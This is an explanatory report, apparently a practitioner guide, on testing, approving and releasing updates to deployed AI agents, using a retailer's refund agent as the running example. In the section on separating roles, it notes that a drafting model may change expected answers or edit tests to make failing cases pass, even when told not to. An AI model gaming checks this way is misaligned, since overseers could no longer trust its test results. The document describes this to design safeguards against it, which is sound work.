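Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so the search included many bad candidates that could score well by chance. The problem also appeared when the researchers started from instructions that already worked well, which is closer to a company updating a live agent. In the first four runs on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, the reported gain on the 16 selection items averaged 14.1 points, but accuracy on the other items did not change.

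The gains reported by GEPA, the prompt optimiser that learns from written feedback, were also too high. With 16 validation items, the reported improvement on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but the real one was 1.2. This does not undermine the results published by Agrawal and colleagues, who used separate test sets. But a company should not treat the optimiser's own validation score as evidence for release.

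An update can raise the score on the cases used to select it and still lower performance on other cases. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run in which an optimiser accepted one of 20 edits to a question-answering skill. The score rose from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection cases but fell by 3.22 points on held-out cases. In a mathematics run, GEPA gained 6.0 points on the selection cases, more than luck would usually produce, and much of that gain carried over to new problems.

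### Freezing the candidate and using fresh cases

The remedy is to test the chosen candidate on cases that played no part in writing or choosing it. The team can try as many drafts as it likes on its development cases, then lock one against further edits before this test. Luck on the development cases doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the candidate's expected score in this test is its true rate.

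Hu and Tang tried a small version of this check, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many real improvements, and they estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

Fresh cases also run out. If the candidate fails and an engineer reads the failures to repair it, those cases become development cases, and the repaired version needs new ones. The old cases are still useful in the regression pool, but passing them is no longer independent evidence.

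Hu and Tang compared the simple rule of keeping a draft if it scores better with three stricter rules, and none of the stricter rules produced better instructions over whole runs. Requiring statistical significance meant losing 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task. That loss matters during a search, when a bad draft harms nobody. A company deciding whether to release the final candidate has more reason to be strict, because it would bear the consequences of any errors.

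### Showing that a candidate is no worse

Most updates are supposed to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Teams often check the rest by looking for a statistically significant fall in the pass rate and approving the new version if they find none. But a smaller test is more likely to miss a real fall, so it makes a worse version more likely to be approved. If the current version passes 90 of 100 cases and the new version passes 87 of another 100, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results are also consistent with a fall of about ten percentage points.

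A non-inferiority test, a method common in drug trials, requires evidence that the candidate is not worse than the incumbent by more than a set margin. The team chooses the margin in advance, then calculates the lowest plausible value of the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. If the margin is three points, the candidate passes only if that value is above −3. A test too small to rule out a larger loss therefore gives a result of "not shown" instead of approval.

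If both versions have a true success rate of 90% and the margin is three points, the candidate needs about 1,240 test cases per version to have an 80% chance of passing. If both versions are tested on the same cases and disagree on 6% of them, half in each direction, about 410 cases are enough.

Losses that each test tolerates can add up over successive updates, including under ESCROW's floor. Ten updates in a row would lower an agent's pass rate from 90% to 54% if each lost 5% of the current rate, even though each update passed its own test.

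Comparing every candidate with one fixed earlier version stops this, but that version has to change eventually. By April, a January version would have the wrong return window, so comparing new candidates with it would penalise them for following the new rule.

### When the grader favours the candidate

These calculations assume the grader is right. Suppose a model grader passes 95% of correct outcomes but also 20% of wrong ones. It would score the incumbent at 87.5% instead of 90%, and the candidate at 85.25% instead of 87%. The measured fall would shrink from three points to 2.25, and detecting it with separate sets would take about 2,900 cases per version instead of 1,400.

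A grader that treats the versions differently does more harm. Under the new returns skill, the agent tells customers the last day for a return, and this extra detail might make a model grader more likely to pass a wrong answer. If the grader passes half of the candidate's wrong outcomes but still only 20% of the incumbent's, the candidate will score 89.15% and the incumbent 87.5%. Adding cases would only make the wrong conclusion, that the candidate is better, look more certain.

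To calibrate the model grader, the team has a person or a reliable program score a sample of both versions' outcomes, then measures how far the grader favours the candidate. In this example, the grader shows a gain of 1.65 points when there is actually a loss of 3, so it favours the candidate by 4.65 points. The team can subtract that amount from the grader's result, with an allowance for the uncertainty in the sample. An old calibration may not apply to a new candidate, because each update can change how the agent writes.

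### Evidence-Governed Evolution

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines these safeguards in a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution. In this single-author preprint, Lonkar tested the procedure in a statistical simulation but not on a real agent.

Before testing, the organisation chooses one or more primary objectives, which the update should improve, and a set of protected capabilities, which it should not damage. It also sets the smallest improvement worth having, δ, and the largest tolerable loss, ε. A frozen candidate may go forward to a limited release if it meets all of these conditions:

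1. On at least one primary objective, it beats the incumbent by at least δ.
2. On every protected capability, it is no more than ε below a fixed reference version.
3. It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on which tools it may use. A high score can't make up for failing one.

The retailer's primary objective could be correct decisions on orders placed on or after 1 March. The retailer would protect decisions on earlier orders and on gift-card refunds, and a mandatory check could confirm that the candidate has no new payment permissions.

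The first two conditions apply to a cautious estimate of the difference rather than the observed score:

L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [w̄ + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

The everyday grader scores both versions on n fresh cases, and d̄ is the average difference in score. The team then scores m further cases with both the everyday grader and a more trusted reference procedure. w̄ is the average amount by which the everyday grader overstates the candidate's advantage, compared with the reference procedure. The two square roots allow for chance in each sample, and e and c are the risks the team accepts that these allowances are too small.

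The risks must shrink with each new candidate, or one will eventually pass by chance. For the j-th test, with R measures, Lonkar sets e and c to 3α/(π²j²R). These risks total no more than α, however many candidates the system proposes. With α at 5% and three measures, each risk is about 0.5% for the first candidate and 0.005% for the tenth.

When the reference version becomes outdated, a bridge test checks on fresh cases that the proposed replacement is no more than a set tolerance ρ below the old reference. The current agent can then be below the original reference by at most ε plus the sum of all the bridge tolerances. If ε is three points and the company has replaced the reference three times with a tolerance of one point each time, the limit is six points.

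That sum is valid only if the measure and the mix of cases stay the same. A new return window changes which answers are right, so the retailer could not keep using its old return-window measure past 1 March. It could still use a bridge test for capabilities that the rule does not affect, such as refunding to the original payment method.

### What Lonkar's simulation found

Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates under each of nine conditions. On average, half the candidates were good, improving the primary score by 25 points, and half were harmful, lowering it by 10. The grader's bias towards candidates was 0, 10 or 25 points. Lonkar compared the full procedure with a version that skipped the calibration.

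When the grader was 25 points too generous, a harmful candidate appeared 15 points better than the incumbent. The uncalibrated version accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, whether it used 5,000 cases or 80,000. The calibrated version accepted none under any of the nine conditions. With a bias of 10 points or less, neither version accepted a harmful candidate, so this difference between them depends on a very generous grader.

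Calibration also blocked some good candidates. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the full procedure accepted between 53% and 76% of them, and the rate had no clear relation to the size of the grader's bias. With 20,000 cases, it accepted all of them.

In another test, the calibration cases came from a different source and showed a bias of only 5 points when the real bias was 25. The procedure then accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign. A company could make the same mistake by calibrating its grader on simple returns and applying the result to disputed ones.

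The main practical obstacle is the number of cases needed. According to Lonkar's planning table, a candidate whose true result is ten points better than the threshold needs 16,913 test cases and 67,651 calibration cases for each measure. By the hundredth test, the total reaches 231,929. If people did the reference scoring, at Commey's rough estimate of more than a dollar per answer, scoring both versions on the first set of calibration cases would cost over $135,000.

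The sample sizes are this large partly because the bounds allow for two versions that disagree on every case, as they do in the simulation. When versions agree on 93% of cases, the measured difference between them varies much less. Lonkar notes that bounds that account for the measured variation could be tighter. For now, the structure of the procedure is therefore more useful to a company than its sample sizes.

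### Stopping a test early

A team may not need the full number of runs if the result is clear, but stopping whenever the score looks good makes a false alarm more likely. Checking an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm risk five times at equal intervals raises the risk to about 14%. A sequential test sets its stopping rule in advance to avoid this increase.

AgentAssay uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A team might use it to distinguish an agent that is right 90% of the time from one that has fallen to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. With these settings, the test keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each success lowers the total by 0.118, because successes are slightly more likely from the better agent, and each failure raises it by 0.693. The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89.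 From the start, it takes 20 successes in a row to pass or five failures in a row to fail, and each failure offsets about six successes.

Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, whether the agent is at 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the agent at 80%, but the formula printed in the paper does not produce that figure.

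In Bhardwaj's experiments with four models on shopping, support and programming tasks, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents passed every run, so the test stopped at about the same point each time. It would usually need more runs for an agent that sometimes fails.

The perfect pass rates also mean there was no regression to catch. AgentAssay reports zero power for both the fixed and the sequential test, and 86% power for a method that compares "behavioural fingerprints". These fingerprints summarise features such as answer length and tool use, so the method detected changes in how the agents behaved, not in whether they were right. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

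The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored records without running the agent. The retailer could check its current agent this way, but a proposed update has no records until someone runs it, as the paper acknowledges.

*PACE* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses early stopping to decide whether a candidate should replace the incumbent. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate in each case where the two versions disagree. The stake grows by half if the candidate was right and halves if the incumbent was. To keep the risk of accepting a worthless candidate to 5%, the test accepts a candidate only once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. The 5% applies to each candidate separately, so if a drafting model proposes 20 worthless candidates and each carries the full 5% risk, the chance of accepting at least one is 64%.

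### Running part of a benchmark

Companies that test every day can also save time by running fewer cases. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The researchers used 287 earlier runs to design shorter tests and 287 later runs to check how closely scores on those tests matched scores on the full benchmark.

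The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Questions run | Random choice | Fixed set spread across difficulty levels | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

An adaptive test picks each question based on the answers so far. The adaptive figures for 100 and 200 questions come from the more elaborate of two statistical models the researchers tried, and the figure for 300 comes from the simpler one. Adaptive testing was the most accurate, but Meta deployed the fixed sets because they are simpler to run and let developers compare results on the same questions across versions. The sets of 100 to 400 questions also worked reasonably well on five other families of agents without adjustment.

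She and Lin warn that they measured how well a short test reproduces the full score and ranking, not how often it leads to the right release decision. They did not count missed regressions or false alarms. An average error of 1.4 points could easily change whether a candidate passes a three-point margin. The full score is also uncertain, because the 519 questions are only a sample of what users ask.

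The researchers also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had almost always passed or failed. This was less accurate than the other methods for the same number of questions. It would also be a poor way to look for regressions, because if the retailer reused old results for refunds its agent had always handled correctly, it would not see the update break any of them.

### A test plan for 1 March

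The retailer can use these methods without running tens of thousands of cases. It has three groups of cases to consider: orders placed on or after 1 March, earlier orders that are 15 to 30 days old, and all cases the new rule does not change.

For the first group, comparing the candidate with the incumbent isn't useful, because the incumbent still applies the 30-day rule and any reasonable candidate would beat it. The retailer needs a fixed target instead, such as 95% correct. If the candidate fails no more than 14 of 450 cases, the retailer can be reasonably confident that it meets the target. A candidate with a true accuracy of 98% would pass this test about 96% of the time.

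The other two groups need non-inferiority tests against the incumbent. A candidate has to pass all three tests, and a good one would do so only 51% of the time if each test had 80% power. Raising the power to 95% in the second and third groups takes about 720 shared cases in each, assuming a three-point margin and versions that disagree on 6% of cases. The whole plan then requires about 3,300 conversations, or three times that if every case has to succeed on three runs.

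The retailer should draw the second group from January and February records instead of waiting for March traffic. Those records contain many more requests about orders of that age, and a program can work out the right answer from the dates. In March, such orders account for one conversation in a hundred, so finding 720 would take 72,000 conversations.

Lonkar's procedure keeps the current version whenever the evidence is inconclusive. That is sensible for an optional improvement, but from 1 March the current version will be following the wrong rule. The retailer has to start testing early enough to fix a candidate and retest it on fresh cases, or have staff ready to handle the affected returns if no version has passed by that date.

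## Who approves an update, and what can a reviewer catch?

If the retailer's update for 1 March passes its tests, somebody still has to decide whether it goes live. The test results aren't enough to decide this, because the tests compare the agent with an answer key that a person or a model wrote. If the writer misread the rule, a perfect score means the agent follows the misreading. The approver has to judge whether the update states the rule the retailer wants, and whether there is enough evidence that the agent will apply it without getting worse at other work.

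### Sorting changes by risk

A company that puts every edit through the same approval will either delay trivial edits or rush dangerous ones. *Change Management for Agent Systems* (agent-axiom, 2026), a chapter of an online handbook for practitioners, divides changes into three classes.

| Class | Examples | What the handbook requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rewording, harmless search adjustments | A second person reads the change, which then goes live directly |
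| Medium | A restructured prompt, a different model for some requests | The same reading, plus tests and a canary release to a few users |
| High | A new power to change records, a relaxed policy, more autonomy | All of the above, plus a policy review, formal approval and a staged release |

The handbook's text classes a relaxed policy as high-risk, but the short program it includes for assigning risk classes rates any policy change as medium unless the change also affects the agent's power to change records or send data outside the company. If the retailer copied the program, an extension of the return window from 30 days to 60 would therefore be rated medium and get lighter treatment than the text requires. The handbook presents the code as a simple sketch, but a real classifier could contain the same kind of mistake and apply it to every change.

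The program rates any prompt edit as medium risk or higher, so replacing "30" with "14" could not pass as a minor rewording, as it might under the AWS tiers. The retailer's full update is high-risk anyway, because it alters the tool that pays refunds.

The handbook may single out relaxed rules because they cost the company money. But tightening a rule, as the retailer's update does, can do as much harm to customers. It would be safer to choose the class by the worst plausible result, considering how many people the change affects, how much money is involved and whether the company can correct the mistake.

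agent-axiom also counts test cases, grading rules and approval rules as changes that need review. If an engineer lowers the required score from 95% to 90% so that a candidate passes, the agent's files are the same as before, but the retailer has accepted a higher error rate.

For each significant change, the handbook recommends a short set of documents covering what is changing and why, its risk class, which tests apply, how to undo it and how much damage it could do. For the 1 March change, the damage estimate might be a worst case of 200 wrong refusals on the first day. A drafting model can write most of these documents, but someone else should check the risk class, because a low rating would exempt the draft from scrutiny.

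### Separating the drafter, the tester and the approver

Accountants have long used separation of duties, so that the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it. For agents, this means that whoever drafts an update does not decide what counts as a correct answer or whether the update goes live. The retailer could divide the work as follows.

| Role | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
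| Drafting model | The candidate's prompt, skills and proposed checks | Test cases, the grader, permissions, the live version |
| Tester | Test cases and the grader | The candidate |
| Returns manager | The written rule and the expected answers | The test results |
| Release software | The live version, and only to an approved candidate | Anything else |

A drafting model may undermine a test simply by following an engineer's request to make a failing case pass, since the shortest way may be to change the expected answer. Sometimes that is the right fix, such as when the answer key still has the old 30-day window. The model should therefore be able to propose a correction to a test, but as a separate change that goes to the tester.

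The drafting model may edit the tests even if it is told not to, so it is safer to give it an account without write access to those files. HERA does this in effect by keeping its scoring rules out of the editor's reach.

Even when drafting and testing are separate roles, both can rest on the same misreading of a policy. ESCROW uses models to write both the edits and the test cases, in different calls. If both calls treat "before 1 March" as including 1 March, the incorrect update will pass its test. The returns manager can prevent this by approving the expected answers for a few boundary cases before anyone drafts the update. This takes her a few minutes, and she doesn't need to know how prompts work.

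The approval also has to apply to one exact version. AWS's numbered snapshots help because nobody can alter them. If an engineer fixes a typo after the returns manager approves the update, the result is a new version that she has not approved.

### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a review process for prompt changes when an unreviewed one went live. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok repeatedly referred to claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X had asked about unrelated subjects, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

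In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote. It promised to publish Grok's prompts so the public could comment on every change, and to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

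This is xAI's own account. Engadget noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible, and The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also attributed a February incident to an unauthorised prompt change.

The incident concerns access more than the quality of review. If an engineer's account can write directly to the live prompt, approval depends on the engineer choosing to ask for it. The retailer can prevent this by letting only the release software change the live configuration. It can also run a program every few minutes that compares the live files with the approved snapshot, to detect unapproved edits no matter who made them. Publishing prompts helps outsiders notice a bad change, but usually only after it has reached users.

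### What a reader of the edit can see

Reviewers usually work from a diff, which shows the lines an edit adds and removes. Some kinds of fault are easier to spot in a diff than others.

| Fault in the update | What the diff shows | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The draft has "after 1 March" where the rule has "from 1 March" | The wrong word, if the reader has the rule at hand | A test order placed on 1 March |
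| The refund tool loses its upper limit | The deleted limit | A test refund above the limit |
| An unedited help article still promises 30 days | Nothing | A search for every copy of the rule |
| The draft moves policy text into skills, word for word | The same words in new places | Tests on tasks that depend on several clauses |
| General advice makes the agent worse at another task | Sensible-looking advice | Separate scores for each kind of task |

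The last two rows come from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Commey. A careful reader could have approved both edits, because neither contained a false statement. The harm depended on how a particular model responded to the text.

Program code is easier to review than a prompt because a reviewer can often work out the result by following the code line by line. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about approving changes written by AI and by people. For AI-written code, 55% considered reasoning through critical cases themselves to be enough evidence for approval, compared with 29% for code written by people. This method is less reliable for a prompt, because a model can fail to follow a correct instruction. The reviewer learns more by running the case and reading the conversation.

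A subject expert can catch errors in those conversations that a general test misses. Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability*, a consultancy's account of a client project, describes an agent that answered questions about health insurance data. A clinical reviewer asked it for hospital readmission rates among one group of patients and got a plausible number, but then found that the agent had included patients from a second insurance programme, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started the period a year too early. The automated test had passed the answer because the query ran and the output looked reasonable. This single anecdote doesn't establish how often experts catch such errors, but it illustrates why the returns manager should see some of the agent's answers as well as its instructions.

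For the 1 March update, she could compare the announced rule with the new wording, then read six conversations, one for each boundary case in the test plan. Having her approve the code would add little protection, so an engineer would review the refund tool and the search for old copies.

### What happens to review as the number of changes grows

Models can draft updates faster than people can read them. The best measurements of the effect come from program code, so they apply to prompts and skills only by analogy.

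*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

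| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Active reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated reviewer examined | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, even though they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

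An approval without comment may still be careful, since some changes have nothing wrong with them. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. Similar measures could miss a wrong refund rule for weeks, because staff reverse an update only after somebody notices the fault.

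*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 61% had received no review. That figure alone is weak evidence that AI-written changes are reviewed less, because projects differ in how much they review. In projects with both AI and human authors, AI-written changes were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones, 71% against 65%.

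According to the paper, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of all AI-written changes in those shared projects and 31% of human-written ones. But about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were commands to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A company that counts every human comment as oversight would therefore overstate how much people evaluate the changes.

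In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, and 44% said they would block one if they were still uncertain, compared with 19% for a human-written change. The survey recorded what developers said they do, whereas He and colleagues recorded what reviewers did as their workload grew. Review records do show some extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review on AI-generated code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

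A change's complexity may matter more in review than who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This is a reason for the retailer to keep updates small. A reviewer is more likely to find one wrong date in a ten-line edit than in a prompt that an optimiser has entirely rewritten.

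Reviewers may also become less attentive over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists automation bias, in which people trust automated output too readily, and decision fatigue from repeated requests for approval. It bases these arguments on earlier research and does not measure how many approvals a person can handle. A company can measure this itself by putting a few known faults into the review queue, but never into a version that could go live, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

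### Can a model do the reviewing?

Models are becoming good at finding bugs in code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. A model could inspect the whole project, and it succeeded if its five most important comments included the known bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

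Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was accepted, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of those. The other half were discovered only after acceptance, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of them. The second figure is the better argument for automated review, because the original process had missed those bugs. However, the test does not count false alarms, and people will ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

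The models scored up to 25.5% lower on two large private projects, where more of the bugs depended on information about the project that wasn't in the edited lines. Yang and colleagues also found cases where a model relied on a misleading description of the change. This matters when a drafting model writes the explanation for its own edit. The retailer could have the reviewing model compare the edit with the policy before it reads the explanation.

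Reviewers often don't know the business rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on five short programs, each with one planted bug that was wrong only by the conventions of a trade. One program calculated part-year insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year when the convention called for the actual number of days. Depending on the program, the reviewers found the bug in 0% to 100% of attempts. The arithmetic was enough for them to suspect a flat tax rate, but the code held no such clue to more obscure conventions. The experiment is tiny, but the same problem arises with a return window, where neither 14 nor 30 days looks wrong to a reviewer who doesn't have the rule.

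Adding a model's comments to a human review may not help the reviewer find the worst faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no more severe ones, and saved no time. The comments had redirected their attention. It may work better to have the model do a defined check, such as comparing every number in the draft with the policy, and have the person read the rule and the conversations first.

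### Approval on automated tests alone

Some companies already let changes go live without a person's approval. VentureBeat, a technology news site, regularly surveys its readers and panel members about this. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the answers from organisations that deploy autonomous agents.

| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
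|---|---|---|
| Allow some production changes on automated tests alone, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The 56% consists of 32% that already allow it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% that are working towards it. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% of them deploy no autonomous agents, so the percentages are based on about 118 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. Plumb gives no sample size for July.

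The two waves are only loosely comparable, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of volunteers. Agreement dropped from 88% to 61% even among respondents who make the final decision on buying AI, so the rise in their share of the sample, from 44% to 53%, doesn't explain the overall fall. Other answers also changed suspiciously fast. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools went from 31% to 59% in one month, which may mean that the August group came from different kinds of company. Plumb sees a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations but acknowledges that it may not extend to the wider market.

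In an earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times partly reprinted, the figure was two-thirds, apparently as a share of all respondents, including those without agents. The August figure on that basis is 47%, so the two-thirds should not be compared with 75% and 56%. The survey also covers production changes in general, not only edits to an agent's prompt or skills.

The main argument for automatic approval is that human review causes delay. If a faulty prompt wrongly refuses 200 customers a day, waiting a day for a reviewer to approve the correction means another 200 wrong refusals. A reviewer who approves dozens of edits without comment may add little, and each unnecessary request takes time from the changes that need her attention. Automated tests also cover hundreds of cases, far more than she could read.

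However, in August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed customers at least once in the past year. A company with one failure in a thousand releases would count, so this is not a failure rate, but it shows that passing is weak proof of safety for many firms. Automated tests are weakest on questions about what the company wants. For example, someone has to decide whether an exchanged jacket starts a new return period before the retailer can test for the right answer.

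The retailer can use that division, with a person approving new rules, expected answers and permissions. Edits that only help the agent follow an approved rule can go live without a person's approval if they pass tests that cover the affected tasks well and the first release is small. For example, if the agent keeps forgetting to look up the order date, a clearer sentence in the skill could be released this way. A person would still have to approve a new exception, however well it scored. Agent Gym is stricter and requires an expert to approve every correction rule, which is workable while corrections are rare.

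### What the law requires when a deployed agent changes

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates changes mainly for systems that it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must first show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

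Under the same article, a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. Under Article 25, a company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties, so editing a supplier's agent may bring new obligations.

Many customer-service agents fall outside these rules because their tasks, such as refunding a jacket, are not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. An agent that checked mortgage applicants' income in the EU would be harder to classify, since the Act covers creditworthiness but exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, unless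 the system profiles people.

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses apply from December 2027, according to Splunk's *How to Evaluate AI Systems*. Transparency duties already apply to ordinary service agents. Since 2 August 2026, a company has had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An update that removed this notice from the retailer's prompt could break the law even though the agent is not high-risk.

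US medical-device law has a more developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the protocol.

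Refund agents need no such authorisation, but the retailer could use the same approach. The returns manager might approve in advance any return window between 14 and 60 days, provided the updated agent reaches a required score on a fixed set of boundary tests. Once she had announced a Christmas extension to 45 days, the update could go live after passing those tests, without further approval. A rule for exchanged goods would fall outside the plan and need her approval.

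A company may have to answer for what its agent tells customers, whoever approved the update. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's advice to a man booking flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

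The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website over another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and other countries may treat such claims differently. But it suggests that a correct help-centre article may not protect the retailer if its agent promises 30 days on a March order. Checks on payments miss faults like this. Records of the tests and the approval could help the retailer argue that it took reasonable care, but only if the tests covered what the agent told customers as well as what it paid them.

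## How is an approved update released in stages and withdrawn?

Suppose the returns manager approves the refund agent's update on 2 February. Customers see no change until the retailer configures the release software to set which version serves which customers. The retailer can first test the new version on copies of real requests, then let it serve a small share of customers. If something goes wrong, the retailer can withdraw the new version, but software can't reverse any refunds that version has already paid.

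### Pinning the live version

Pinning a version means naming the exact numbered version that customers get. Without a pin, saving an edit can be enough to release it. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, even a single prompt edit creates a new version, and an agent serves its newest version by default, according to Microsoft's guide to configuring agents. *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a Microsoft post from October 2026, advises teams to pin the current version before they create a candidate, and later to promote the exact version they tested instead of whichever version is "latest" by then. Developers can also mark a version as a draft to keep it out of "latest", but this setting is off by default.

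In *Managed Agents tutorial*, Nowicki (2026) gives an example on Anthropic's platform in which an agent sorts support tickets among four teams. Version 1 sorts 19 of 20 tickets correctly. Version 2 adds a rule that sends any ticket mentioning usage or rate limits to the platform team. Because customers pay by usage, billing tickets mention usage too, and version 2 sorts only two of the five billing tickets correctly, down from four. Nowicki then points the callers back to version 1, which again sorts four of the five correctly.

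Five tickets per team are too few to measure much. Version 1 had also sorted every platform ticket correctly, so this test could not have shown a benefit from the new rule. The example is more useful for showing how to withdraw an update. Version 1 stayed on the server, so going back to it required no rebuild.

Anthropic's platform has no built-in approval step, and anyone with a workspace key can create a version. Nowicki suggests reviewing changes to the pinned version number. Staff can then create versions freely, but none reaches a customer until someone approves the new number.

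### Rehearsing on real requests

In a shadow run, the candidate gets copies of real requests while the incumbent answers the customers. The software records what the candidate would have done but does not act on it. The retailer could run all 20,000 daily conversations through the candidate this way, for roughly double the model cost. A fault that arises in one conversation in 2,000 would then occur about ten times a day, though someone would still have to find it. A program can list the conversations in which the two versions decide differently, but if they disagree on 1% of them, someone has to read 200 conversations a day.

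The shadow copy must not reach the real refund tool, because it could refund customers twice. The retailer needs a stand-in for the tool that records the request and reports success. Microsoft gives a similar warning about Foundry's Agent Optimizer, which tests its drafts by running them. Any calls the agent makes to outside services during these tests are real and can incur charges or alter records.

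Lookups can also mislead the candidate. If the incumbent has just refunded an order, the candidate will see the refund and may refuse to issue one. The stand-in should return each order as it was when the conversation began.

A shadow run is also less reliable in long conversations, because the customer is replying to the incumbent. If only the candidate asks for a photo of a damaged jacket, the customer won't send one, and the retailer will learn little from the candidate's later decisions. The comparison works best when the first message and the order record contain all the relevant facts.

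For a known failure, Microsoft (2026) recommends testing the proposed fix by replaying the recorded run that failed. This uses fewer resources than a full shadow run but, like Chronicle's recordings, covers only the recorded case.

### What a 5% canary can reveal

In a canary release, the candidate serves a small share of real customers, and its actions take effect. Microsoft's training module *Implement progressive deployment strategies* describes a release that starts at 5% of traffic for 24 hours, then moves to 25%, 50% and 100% over several days. Foundry's support for traffic splitting seems to depend on the kind of agent. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agents* shows a 90/10 split for agents that customers package as their own programs, but the general configuration guide lists the lack of traffic splitting as a limitation.

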